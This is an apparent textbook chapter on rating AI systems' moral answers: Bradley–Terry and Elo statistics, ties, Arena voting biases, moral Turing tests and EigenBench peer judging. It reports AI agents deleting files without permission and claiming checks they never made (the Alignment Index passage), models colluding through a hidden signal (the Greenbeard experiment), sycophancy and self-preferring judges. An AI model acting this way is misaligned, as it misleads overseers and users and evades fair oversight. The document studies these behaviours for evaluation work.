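The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Multiplying a difference in log-odds by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, converts it to Elo points, so the log-odds of 0.405 become a gap of about 70 points. Only the gap has meaning, so ratings of 1,070 and 1,000 describe the same result as 70 and 0.

Elo's system also includes a rule for updating ratings after each game:

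new *R*_A = old *R*_A + *K*(*y* − *E*_A)

Here *y* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and *K* controls how much each result changes the ratings. If both systems start at 1,000 and *K* is 32, a win for A raises its rating to 1,016 and lowers B's to 984. A surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one.

Because each step starts from the current ratings, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If A's 120 wins and 80 losses came in random order, with *K* at 32, its lead would fluctuate around 70 points. If all the wins came first, A would finish more than 500 points behind B.

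That sensitivity makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games better reflect their current strength. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that it doesn't suit AI systems because most models don't change once released, and LMSYS, which launched the voting site Chatbot Arena, had the full history of votes. Its Elo ratings had varied considerably, and it had tried to smooth them by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. It then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, which made the ratings much more stable and gave better confidence intervals. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also use Bradley–Terry because it ignores order.

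This method assumes that each system stays the same, but companies can update a hosted model without notice. LMSYS once pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the versions scored 1,201 and 1,152, though LMSYS thought a change in the site's users might explain part of the gap. Evaluators should therefore fix the exact version of each system before they collect any votes.

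Researchers disagree on how accurate the Bradley–Terry model is when some systems have far more votes than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test on two sets of votes that found Bradley–Terry accurate only when votes were spread evenly across systems, and favoured Glicko, a relative of Elo. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, used three other sets to test versions of the rating methods that update after each vote. Bradley–Terry and Glicko-2 predicted outcomes about equally well, and Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points less accurate. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reweights votes to prevent bias from uneven sampling, according to its current rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. An evaluator comparing only two systems can ignore this dispute.

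### Collecting the choices fairly

A ranking model cannot correct for votes that judges cast for the wrong reasons. Judges who know which company made a response may vote based on the company's reputation, so evaluators hide the systems' identities until after the vote. They should also remove any line in which a system names itself.

Some judges favour whichever response they read first. Suppose that in the 200 comparisons A appeared first 100 times and won 70 of those, and appeared second 100 times and won 50. An evaluator who always showed A first would have expected 140 wins instead of 120, and an Elo gap of 147 points instead of 70. The remedy is to show each response first equally often, with the order chosen at random for each judge. An evaluator can also add a term for position to the model:

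log-odds of a win for A = *s*_A − *s*_B ± γ

The sign is plus when A comes first and minus when it comes second. In this example *s*_A − *s*_B and γ are both 0.42, which puts A 74 points ahead. AI judges can read every pair in both orders. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average the two resulting probabilities before fitting any ranking.

Length and formatting are harder to deal with. Tang and colleagues cite research by Wu and Aji, who found that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness. Evaluators can add the difference in length, or in the number of headings and bullet points, as further terms in the model. The scores then estimate which system the judges would prefer if the responses had the same length and formatting. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the Arena rankings, supports a leaderboard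 with this kind of style control.

In ethics, though, judges may be right to value some of what makes a response longer. System B's response to the daughter is longer partly because it suggests asking her father what he wants to know. If thoughtful responses are usually longer, controlling for length will remove some of the credit for thoughtfulness. It is safer to report the result with and without the control, and to read the cases where the winner changes.

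Careless votes pull every win rate towards 50%. Aczel and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company that sells such evaluations, model each judge as making an informed choice with probability *q* and otherwise choosing at random. If *q* were 0.5 for every judge, an observed win rate of 60% would correspond to 70% among informed choices. The model estimates *q* from how well a judge's votes fit the overall ranking, so a careful judge who disagrees with that ranking can get a low *q*, as can happen in cultural consensus theory.

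### What a tie means

Many evaluators also let judges decline to pick a winner. genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*, an online guide, lists four possible votes: one for each model, "Tie" and "Both are bad". For ethical comparisons, "Both acceptable" is a better option than "Tie", because judges who see no winner may think well or badly of both responses.

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. LMSYS and many others count each one as half a win for each side. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension gives ties a probability of their own. It assigns weights to the three outcomes, and the probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum:

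| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| A wins | λ_A |
| B wins | λ_B |
| Tie | ν√(λ_A λ_B) |

The extra quantity ν describes how readily judges declare ties. Suppose that in 200 comparisons they prefer A in 90, B in 60 and neither in 50. Davidson's model then gives λ_A/λ_B = 90/60 = 1.5 and ν = 50/√(90 × 60) = 0.68. A's lead is again 70 points, because with two systems ties affect only ν. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 115 of 200 and cuts its lead to about 53 points. Both figures are valid, but the first measures A's lead only where judges chose a winner and the second includes ties, so a report should give the three raw counts.

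Counting a tie as half a win for each system pulls their ratings together, as if the tie showed that they were equally good. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption on arena votes, of which 30–40% were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of vote outcomes, ties included, by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating method. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the closeness of two models' ratings made almost no difference. In an arena, then, a tie often means that the question was too easy to separate the models.

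In contested moral cases, which are neither easy nor objective, a tie can mean at least three things. A judge may find the responses equally good. She may find them incomparable, because one is kinder, the other is more honest, and she sees no common measure for kindness and honesty. Or she may be undecided but expect to reach a view with more time or facts.

Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone removes a clumsy sentence from System B's response. A judge who had found the two responses exactly equal should now prefer System B's. If she still cannot rank them, she probably regards them as incomparable. The evaluator can find out whether she is undecided by asking what further information would let her decide.

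Forcing a choice hides all this. Thurstone told his students to underline one offence in every pair, even if they had to guess, and essay comparisons usually forbid ties too. When responses are equally good, a forced choice is close to a coin toss and does little harm beyond adding noise. An undecided judge will follow a hunch, which may contain some information. The danger is greatest with incomparable responses, because the judge may settle the matter by something minor that always favours the same system, such as a gentler tone. The 50 ties could then reverse the result:

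| Treatment of the 50 ties | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Forced, and judges guess | about 115 | about 85 | about 53 |
| Forced, and tone always favours B | 90 | 110 | −35 |

Some people refuse to choose. In *Seriousness of Crimes*, which followed Thurstone's method, 80 of the 158 judges who were sent a questionnaire returned it. Another 13 wrote to explain why they thought nobody could answer it, and many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes in the abstract. If those who refuse are the ones who think most about circumstances, the remaining votes will overstate how comparable the items are. A "cannot compare" option, with space for a reason, keeps these judges in the data.

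### Preferred is not the same as acceptable

In Thurstone's study, the least serious offence, vagrancy, served as the zero point, but any other offence would have worked equally well. Elo and Bradley–Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 500 points to every system's score changes no prediction, so no score marks where conduct becomes acceptable.

System A could therefore win 60% of comparisons while both systems behaved badly. Suppose both told the daughter to forge a cheerful letter from her father's doctor, and System A's letter was better written. Judges would prefer that letter, and System A's rating would rise. "Both unacceptable" votes reveal this problem only if the evaluator reports them separately, because a ranking that splits ties evenly counts them the same as "both acceptable" votes.

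A system can also lead the ranking and be more dangerous. For example, System A's 80 losses might include ten responses that no competent judge would tolerate, while System B's 120 losses might all be respectable second choices. The Bradley–Terry model counts each loss the same, whether the response was slightly worse or disastrous. The evaluator therefore also needs to judge each response on its own, such as by asking whether it would be acceptable from a professional in the same position, and to set a limit on failures that no number of wins can offset.

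## What do public votes on AI systems' moral answers measure?

An evaluator without a panel of ethicists could ask the public instead. Arena, the best-known website for comparing AI systems, has collected millions of pairwise choices from its visitors, and psychologists have run smaller experiments in which members of the public rated moral answers. Both show which answers people preferred, but whether they show which answer was ethically better depends on who voted, what they voted on, and what else influenced them.

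### How Arena works

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena and, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, took its present name on 28 January 2026. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, 7 points ahead of the second model and 26 ahead of the tenth. On the Elo scale, it would win about 51% of comparisons with the second and 54% with the tenth.

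*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how LMArena collects votes, which anyone can cast. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it chooses, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes that visitors cast after learning the names don't count towards the site's rankings.

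Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and controls for length and formatting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other corrections. Since September 2025 the company has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into anonymous comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates and adjusts for both biases, but it can't correct for biases that nobody has noticed.

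The founding paper gives the clearest account of who votes. By January 2024, LMSYS had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%. LMSYS expected its users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so voters usually judged a single reply from each system.

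To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS asked Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 of the comparisons and check the facts in each, without knowing which model had written which answer. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, and the students' disagreements with one another mostly to prompts that had no correct answer. Contested moral cases are of that type, so the study provides little evidence about how well public votes work for them.

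### Few of the votes are about ethics

Visitors choose their own prompts, and Arena doesn't publish a ranking for moral questions. When LMSYS sorted early prompts by topic, it found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical queries. The largest held about 1% of the prompts. Ethical questions could be spread over several clusters, but they are unlikely to make up much of the total. LMSYS also acknowledges in the founding paper that it measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

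In November 2025, the company added rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and healthcare, and for the 5.5% of prompts it considered most expert. The medical ranking, which a hospital might consult, combines questions about drug doses with questions about what to tell a dying man.

A large difference in how voters see two systems' moral answers may barely show in an overall ranking. Suppose 1% of prompts are about ethics, and System A wins 70% of the comparisons on those prompts and 50% of all others. Its overall win rate would be 50.2%, a lead of about 1.4 Elo points. On the ethical prompts alone, its lead would be 147 points.

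Rankings also change with the task. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth in the text ranking on 22 November, but Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked it first for coding on the same day, 107 points ahead of the next model. There is no reason to expect the ranking for moral questions to match either one.

The closest thing to an ethical ranking is the Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) launched in October. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents, covering failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have made checks they never made. This provides evidence about conduct, which ordinary votes on chat answers rarely do. Nearly everyone would call these failures wrong, so the index can help to exclude a bad system, but it would not show whether System A or System B had treated the daughter and her father better.

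### Private testing and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Its lead authors work at Cohere, an AI company that submits models to Arena and had complained that one of them rarely appeared. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

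Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each receive a rating with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be, on average, about 20 points above the true value. That is close to the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

Access to data was also unequal. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The team also trained a model on different proportions of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena. A developer with enough votes can thus learn what Arena's voters like. The experiment did not test moral answers,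 but developers could learn which ones please voters in the same way.

Meta's Llama 4 is a public example. The voting site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. The operators added the publicly released version separately and said they would update their policies.

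The operators' rules let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, withdraw them, and receive their ratings privately with a sample of up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). In its reply to the criticism, LMArena noted that its rules for such tests had been public since March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, and to be clearer about which models it had retired. It also defended pre-release tests as a way for the public to try new models early and influence their development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked for more, including a public limit on private versions (three at a time, for example) and permanent publication of every score.

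The rules have since become stricter. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. Under Arena's April 2026 rules, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

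Fresh votes correct for luck in the first set of votes, because that luck doesn't carry over. If a developer chose or trained a version to please Arena's voters, fresh votes won't correct for that, since the version will please the next voters too. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore use prompts and voters that neither developer has had a chance to study.

### What happens when the public rates moral answers?

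Experiments on moral answers avoid irrelevant prompts. Several are versions of the "moral Turing test", which measures whether people can tell a machine's moral judgements from a person's, or whether they rate the machine's at least as highly.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 US adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Participants first rated the quality of the evaluations without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness, and their preference was stronger for moral wrongs than for breaches of social convention. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants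 to identify it. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, about 80% of participants were right more than half the time, and most participants identified the computer's passage in nine of the ten pairs.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. This result concerns perceived expertise and doesn't establish that the model's advice was better, because the raters' impressions were the only standard.

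In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), one of whom is at Google DeepMind, asked people to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guess whether a person or an AI model had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. Participants identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They did not prefer human justifications overall, and they favoured the AI's in especially difficult moral scenarios. But they were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who had actually written it.

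That last result means that removing the label only partly hides the source. Suppose readers guess correctly 70% of the time for both human and AI answers, and believing an answer comes from AI lowers agreement by 10 percentage points. Readers would attribute 70% of the AI answers and 30% of the human answers to AI. Even without labels, agreement with the AI answers would then fall by 4 points relative to the human ones (10 × (0.7 − 0.3)).

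All three studies compared AI with people, whereas a hospital has to choose between two AI systems. If voters know that both answers come from AI, a general prejudice against AI should affect both about equally. The prejudice might still hurt the system that sounds more like a machine if voters aren't told where the answers come from.

### Influences other than ethical quality

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users asking typical questions. But the evidence it cites from *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about private testing and unequal data, which does not show that voters are responding to persuasion. Other studies provide more direct evidence, though it is stronger for some influences on voters than for others.

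**Fluency.** LMSYS's public voters sometimes preferred answers with factual errors that two graduate students caught. GPT-4-Turbo beat the weaker Llama-2-13b in 81% of the public votes, compared with 89% and 87% of the two students' votes. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account. Garcia and colleagues found that typos and first-person pronouns in moral answers influenced whether readers agreed with the answer or thought an AI wrote it, even though a typo has no bearing on the moral question.

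The same study found that response length affected readers' judgements. Some of that effect may be legitimate if the longer answers were also more thoughtful.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Models that affirmed what the user had done left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these responses as higher in quality, so a public vote would have rewarded the flattering system.

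Public votes partly measure whether an answer agrees with the voter's own views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views. In the moral Turing test by Garcia and colleagues, participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits. They may have expected AI to reason this way, or they may have rejected that kind of argument. Asking whether readers agree with an answer cannot distinguish a poor argument from a good one whose conclusion they dislike.

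Votes may partly reflect what voters believe about an answer's source. The best evidence comes from Garcia and colleagues, who found that this belief mattered regardless of who had written the answer. Arena found that voters favour models from the company whose model they have just been talking to. This may be related, but it could equally reflect a preference for a consistent style.

An evaluator can test whether people vote for the response that matches their own view by first asking them what they would do, then showing them the responses. Suppose 200 people read about the dying father. Of these, 120 would write the message at once, and 96 of them prefer System A's response. The other 80 would ask the father first, and 16 of them prefer System A's response. System A wins 112 votes to 88, but it has 80% support in the first group and 20% in the second, so the systems would have tied if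 the groups had been the same size. System A's lead reflects how many voters already held each view and is little evidence of how well either system handled the case.

A second round of voting could keep the verdict the same in both responses and vary only the reasoning, or keep the reasoning and remove the flattering phrases. If the preference disappears when the flattery is removed, the first vote was measuring the effect of the flattery.

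### Does a high Arena score predict good moral reasoning?

*MoReBench*, which grades models' reasoning about moral dilemmas against experts' criteria, compared its scores with Arena scores and with three tests of general, mathematical and coding ability. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The paper concludes that neither user preference nor these abilities can predict how well a model reasons morally.

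That is a good reason not to substitute a model's overall Arena score for a test of moral reasoning. But the comparison covered only 14 models, so the standard 95% confidence interval around the observed correlation of 0.216 is wide, from about −0.36 to 0.67. The comparison could easily have missed a moderately strong relationship.

The two scores also cover different material. Arena's voters judge final answers to all sorts of prompts, while the MoReBench scores in this comparison were for the "thinking traces" that models produce before answering or, for many commercial models, generated summaries of those traces. The trace scores did not reliably predict the same models' final-answer scores. The correlation was 0.47 with a correction for length and 0.21 without, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the mismatch with Arena may therefore come from the difference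 between traces and answers.

The result does not show that the public judges moral answers badly. To test that, an evaluator would have to give the public and the experts the same final answers to the same dilemmas, then compare the public's votes with the experts' scores. Even then, a low correlation would not show which group was right.

### Why ask the public at all?

People affected by a system's conduct have a claim to judge it. If a hospital uses an assistant to talk to dying patients and their families, those patients and families will bear the consequences of whether it is tactful or evasive, and some will know from experience what it is like to be told that someone is dying. A panel of ten ethicists lacks the authority to decide for them how the assistant should behave, and wider participation can help supply that authority.

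Experts are also an unusual group. Of the 53 who wrote the criteria for MoReBench, 73.6% were men, and 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. They may notice considerations that most people miss, but may also share assumptions that most people would question.

Arena's voters choose to take part, and many are probably enthusiasts, so they don't represent the public. More votes don't correct for this. A random sample of 299 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 9 million votes the margin is a small fraction of a point, but if voters differ from the population by 10 points, the result will still be off by 10. Aharoni and colleagues' small representative sample is better evidence of what the public thinks than Arena's millions of votes.

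Arena also gives the vote to the person who wrote the prompt. That works well when the user is the only one affected. In the case of the dying father, the daughter would vote and her father would not, although the message is about his illness and would be sent to him. She might well prefer System A because it did what she asked. The other people affected also have no vote whenever a user asks for help deceiving a partner, disciplining an employee or dividing an inheritance.

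A hospital could recruit patients, relatives and staff, and show each of them the case from the daughter's side and from the father's. It could then ask which response they would want if they had made the request, and which treats everyone involved better. If System A wins on the first question and System B on the second, the hospital will have learned that pleasing the user and treating the father well can conflict. A single vote for the better answer would have hidden this.

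## Can AI models judge one another's values?

Recruiting patients, relatives and staff takes time, and a hospital may want to compare its two assistants on thousands of cases. AI models can read that many responses quickly, so evaluators increasingly use them as judges. On contested cases, evaluators have to decide which models to trust, without an answer key to check them against.

### How EigenBench works

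Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, let the models settle that question among themselves. A group of models judge one another against a written value system, called a constitution, and models that score well get more say as judges. The constitution for "universal kindness", for example, has eight criteria, including whether a response considers everyone it might affect. The team presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has six steps:

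1. Two models respond to the same scenario. Neither sees the constitution or learns that a judge will read its response.
2. A judge, which can be any model in the group, reads the constitution and comments on each response separately. It then picks the better response on each criterion or declares a tie. It doesn't see which models wrote the responses.
3. The judge compares the same two responses in the opposite order. If its choice reverses, both results count as ties.
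4. A statistical model estimates how each judge values each model's responses.
5. These estimates form a trust matrix, a table with a row for each judge and a column for each model it judges.
6. The matrix's principal eigenvector, explained below, gives the scores.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 matter. When one small model, GPT 4.1 Nano, compared two responses without commenting on them first, 42% of the time it chose whichever response came first, even when the order was swapped. Having it comment on each response separately before comparing them reduced this to 24%.

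Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model with Davidson's extension for ties, but gives each model several numbers instead of one. Model *j* has a vector *v*ⱼ describing its responses, and judge *i* has a vector *u*ᵢ describing what it pays attention to. The strength of model *j* in the eyes of judge *i* is:

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose two models have vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.9). Leaving ties aside, a judge with vector (1, 0), which scores only the first entry, prefers the first model 65% of the time, while a judge with vector (0, 1) prefers it 33% of the time. Vectors therefore allow judges to apply the same constitution differently, which a single score per model would not.

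Step 5 converts the strengths into trust:

*T*ᵢⱼ is proportional to *s*ᵢⱼ + (λᵢ/2) × the sum of √(*s*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢₖ) over all other models *k*

Here λᵢ is how readily judge *i* declares ties. Each row of *T* is scaled to sum to 1, so *T*ᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that judge *i* would pick model *j*'s response as the best if it saw all the responses at once.

### A trust matrix by hand

Here is an invented matrix for three models:

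| | Trust in Model 1 | Trust in Model 2 | Trust in Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 as judge** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Model 2 as judge** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Model 3 as judge** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With equal weight for every judge, each model's score is the average of its column: 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. EigenBench then uses these scores as the judges' weights and calculates again. Model 3's new score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the others rise to 0.41 and 0.31. Another round gives 0.416, 0.316 and 0.268. The scores settle at 0.425, 0.325 and 0.25, where a further round changes nothing. A set of scores that the matrix leaves unchanged in this way is its principal eigenvector, *t*:

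*t*ⱼ = *t*₁*T*₁ⱼ + *t*₂*T*₂ⱼ + *t*₃*T*₃ⱼ

Chang and colleagues compare this to a rotating judgeship in which each judge appoints the model it rates highest as its successor. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge.

The formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*Nt*ⱼ), where *N* is the number of models and *t*ⱼ is model *j*'s score, converts the scores to an Elo-style scale that is easier to read. The three models get 1542, 1496 and 1450. Models 2 and 3 tied when the judges had equal weight, but Model 2 now leads Model 3 by 46 points because the method gives less weight to Model 3's judgments.

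### What the evidence shows

The main experiment compared eight models from 2025 on about 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, with around 30,000 comparisons for each of three constitutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for kindness, at 1551, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 1435. The questions were broad, such as what the purpose of life is, and few resembled the daughter's request.

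A second experiment tested five models with each of five personas, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant. The team attributed 79% of the variation in scores to the persona and 21% to the underlying model, and concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. Their calculation attributes to the persona all the variation that the model's average doesn't explain, including cases where a persona affects one model more than another. Milder or more extreme personas would also change the split. The practical lesson for an evaluator is to test each assistant with the instructions it will have in the hospital.

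The models' self-reports were a poor guide to their scores. When the team asked them to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself 7 but ranked sixth of eight, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating, 6.13, and ranked third. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 also gave themselves 7 and ranked first and second.

Seven people, including some of the authors, each judged responses to about 50 scenarios so that their judgements could be compared with the models'. The distance between two judges is the sum of the differences in how much they trusted each model, and ranges from 0 for identical judges to at most 2. The average distance between a person and a model was 0.3130. The average between people was 0.3133, but that includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros, it is about 0.366, so on average the people were further from one another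 than from the models.

That doesn't make the models better representatives of human opinion. If two people hold opposite views, a judge halfway between them is closer to each of them than they are to each other, but shares neither view. The human figures are also based on only about 400 comparisons per person, so some of the distance between people is probably noise.

The choice of scenarios can reverse the result for a particular pair. In a test with five models, these were the kindness scores of two of them:

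| Source of scenarios | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskReddit questions | 1530 | 1468 |
| AI-written dilemmas for AI systems | 1538 | 1493 |
| Opening prompts that volunteers wrote for a chatbot | 1460 | 1559 |

Claude led by 62 points on the first set and trailed by 99 on the third. Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively consistent across the sets. That is fair for most of the models, but an evaluator choosing between these two would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the set. The wording of the constitution mattered less. When five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points, and writing the constitution gave a model no apparent advantage.

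### Are better-behaved models better judges?

Giving high-scoring models more weight makes sense only if models that follow the constitution better are also better at judging whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise and doubt that it holds for every value. They expect kind models to be better judges of kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness. The premise may fail even for kindness, since a generous person may be slower than a cynic to notice manipulation.

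Their best evidence that models can rank one another without an answer key comes from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's answers. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 93 were in the right order. The method was less accurate on pairs of strong models, which are the kind an evaluator comparing two good systems would face. Eleven of the 12 misordered pairs were among the nine best models. Within that group, the method ordered 25 of 36 pairs correctly, while guessing would average 18.

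The result doesn't show that the premise holds for ethics, because answering a science question and judging someone else's answer draw on the same knowledge. A model that knows the answer is B will give B and will also prefer B when judging. But writing a kind letter and recognising unkindness in another letter may require different abilities.

Agreement is also better evidence of correctness in science, where models that are right agree and models that are wrong can be wrong in different ways. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, worked out a condition under which this is enough. They take three models and let each judge the other two. If the models' accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, from best to worst, the first two are certain to identify the third as the worst when:

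*a*₃ < *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 − *m*

Here *m* is the share of questions on which two models may give the same wrong answer. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the guarantee fails once *m* reaches 10%, though the method may still work beyond that point. Each GPQA question has four options, so wrong answers can be spread over three of them. In a dilemma with two options, every mistaken model gives the same answer, and models may well share a moral blind spot. Contested cases have no agreed accuracies to put into the formula.

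An evaluator can test the premise on clear cases by having each model judge pairs in which one response is plainly cruel or dishonest, then checking whether the better-behaved models choose correctly more often. If they do, that would support the premise for obvious faults, though perhaps not for the daughter's request.

Models could also gain influence by favouring their allies. Chang and colleagues tested this, calling it the Greenbeard effect after a theory in evolutionary biology. They instructed copies of one model to put a hidden signal in their responses and to favour any response that contained it, then added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, but the ordinary personas' scores relative to one another barely changed. The colluders did not always follow their instructions, and the team expects that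 more forceful instructions would let them dominate once they were a majority. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this collusion, because the colluders recognise one another's responses by the signal.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Something similar may happen without any instruction. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the team calculated:

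self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The figure is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If a model ranks its answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the figure is 2. Because both ranks refer to the same answer, a model is not penalised for ranking its own good answers highly. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect persisted when the team removed the grading criteria, and it shrank slightly when they named the model that wrote each answer. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

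Other studies disagree about how general self-preference is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges applied detailed criteria, and on two of its tests the bias grew with the length of the answer. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared answers from three model families and found no significant favouritism towards a judge's own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern either. Some of the difference may come from what each study measured, since a judge favouring its own answers is not the same as a judge favouring answers from its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that a simple comparison of scores can mix bias with real differences in quality.

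In ethics, a model's preference for its own answers can come from consistent values rather than a malfunction. A model trained to respect people's stated wishes will follow them in its own answers and rank answers that do so highly when it judges, as would an ethicist with the same view. But the result then depends on which models are judging. If a hospital is choosing between assistants from two companies, it should leave out judge models made by either company, or at least report the result with and without them.

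### How many opinions does a jury of models contain?

Researchers often use several models as a jury to counter the bias of a single model. Qian and colleagues describe earlier research in which a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge. In another project, the Language Model Council, models wrote the questions, answered them and voted on one another's answers.

Juries help less if their members make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this by the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges who would provide as much information:

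effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, while independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Even with access to the right answers, standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

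Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of these shared "errors" are therefore cases where the models sided with a human minority.

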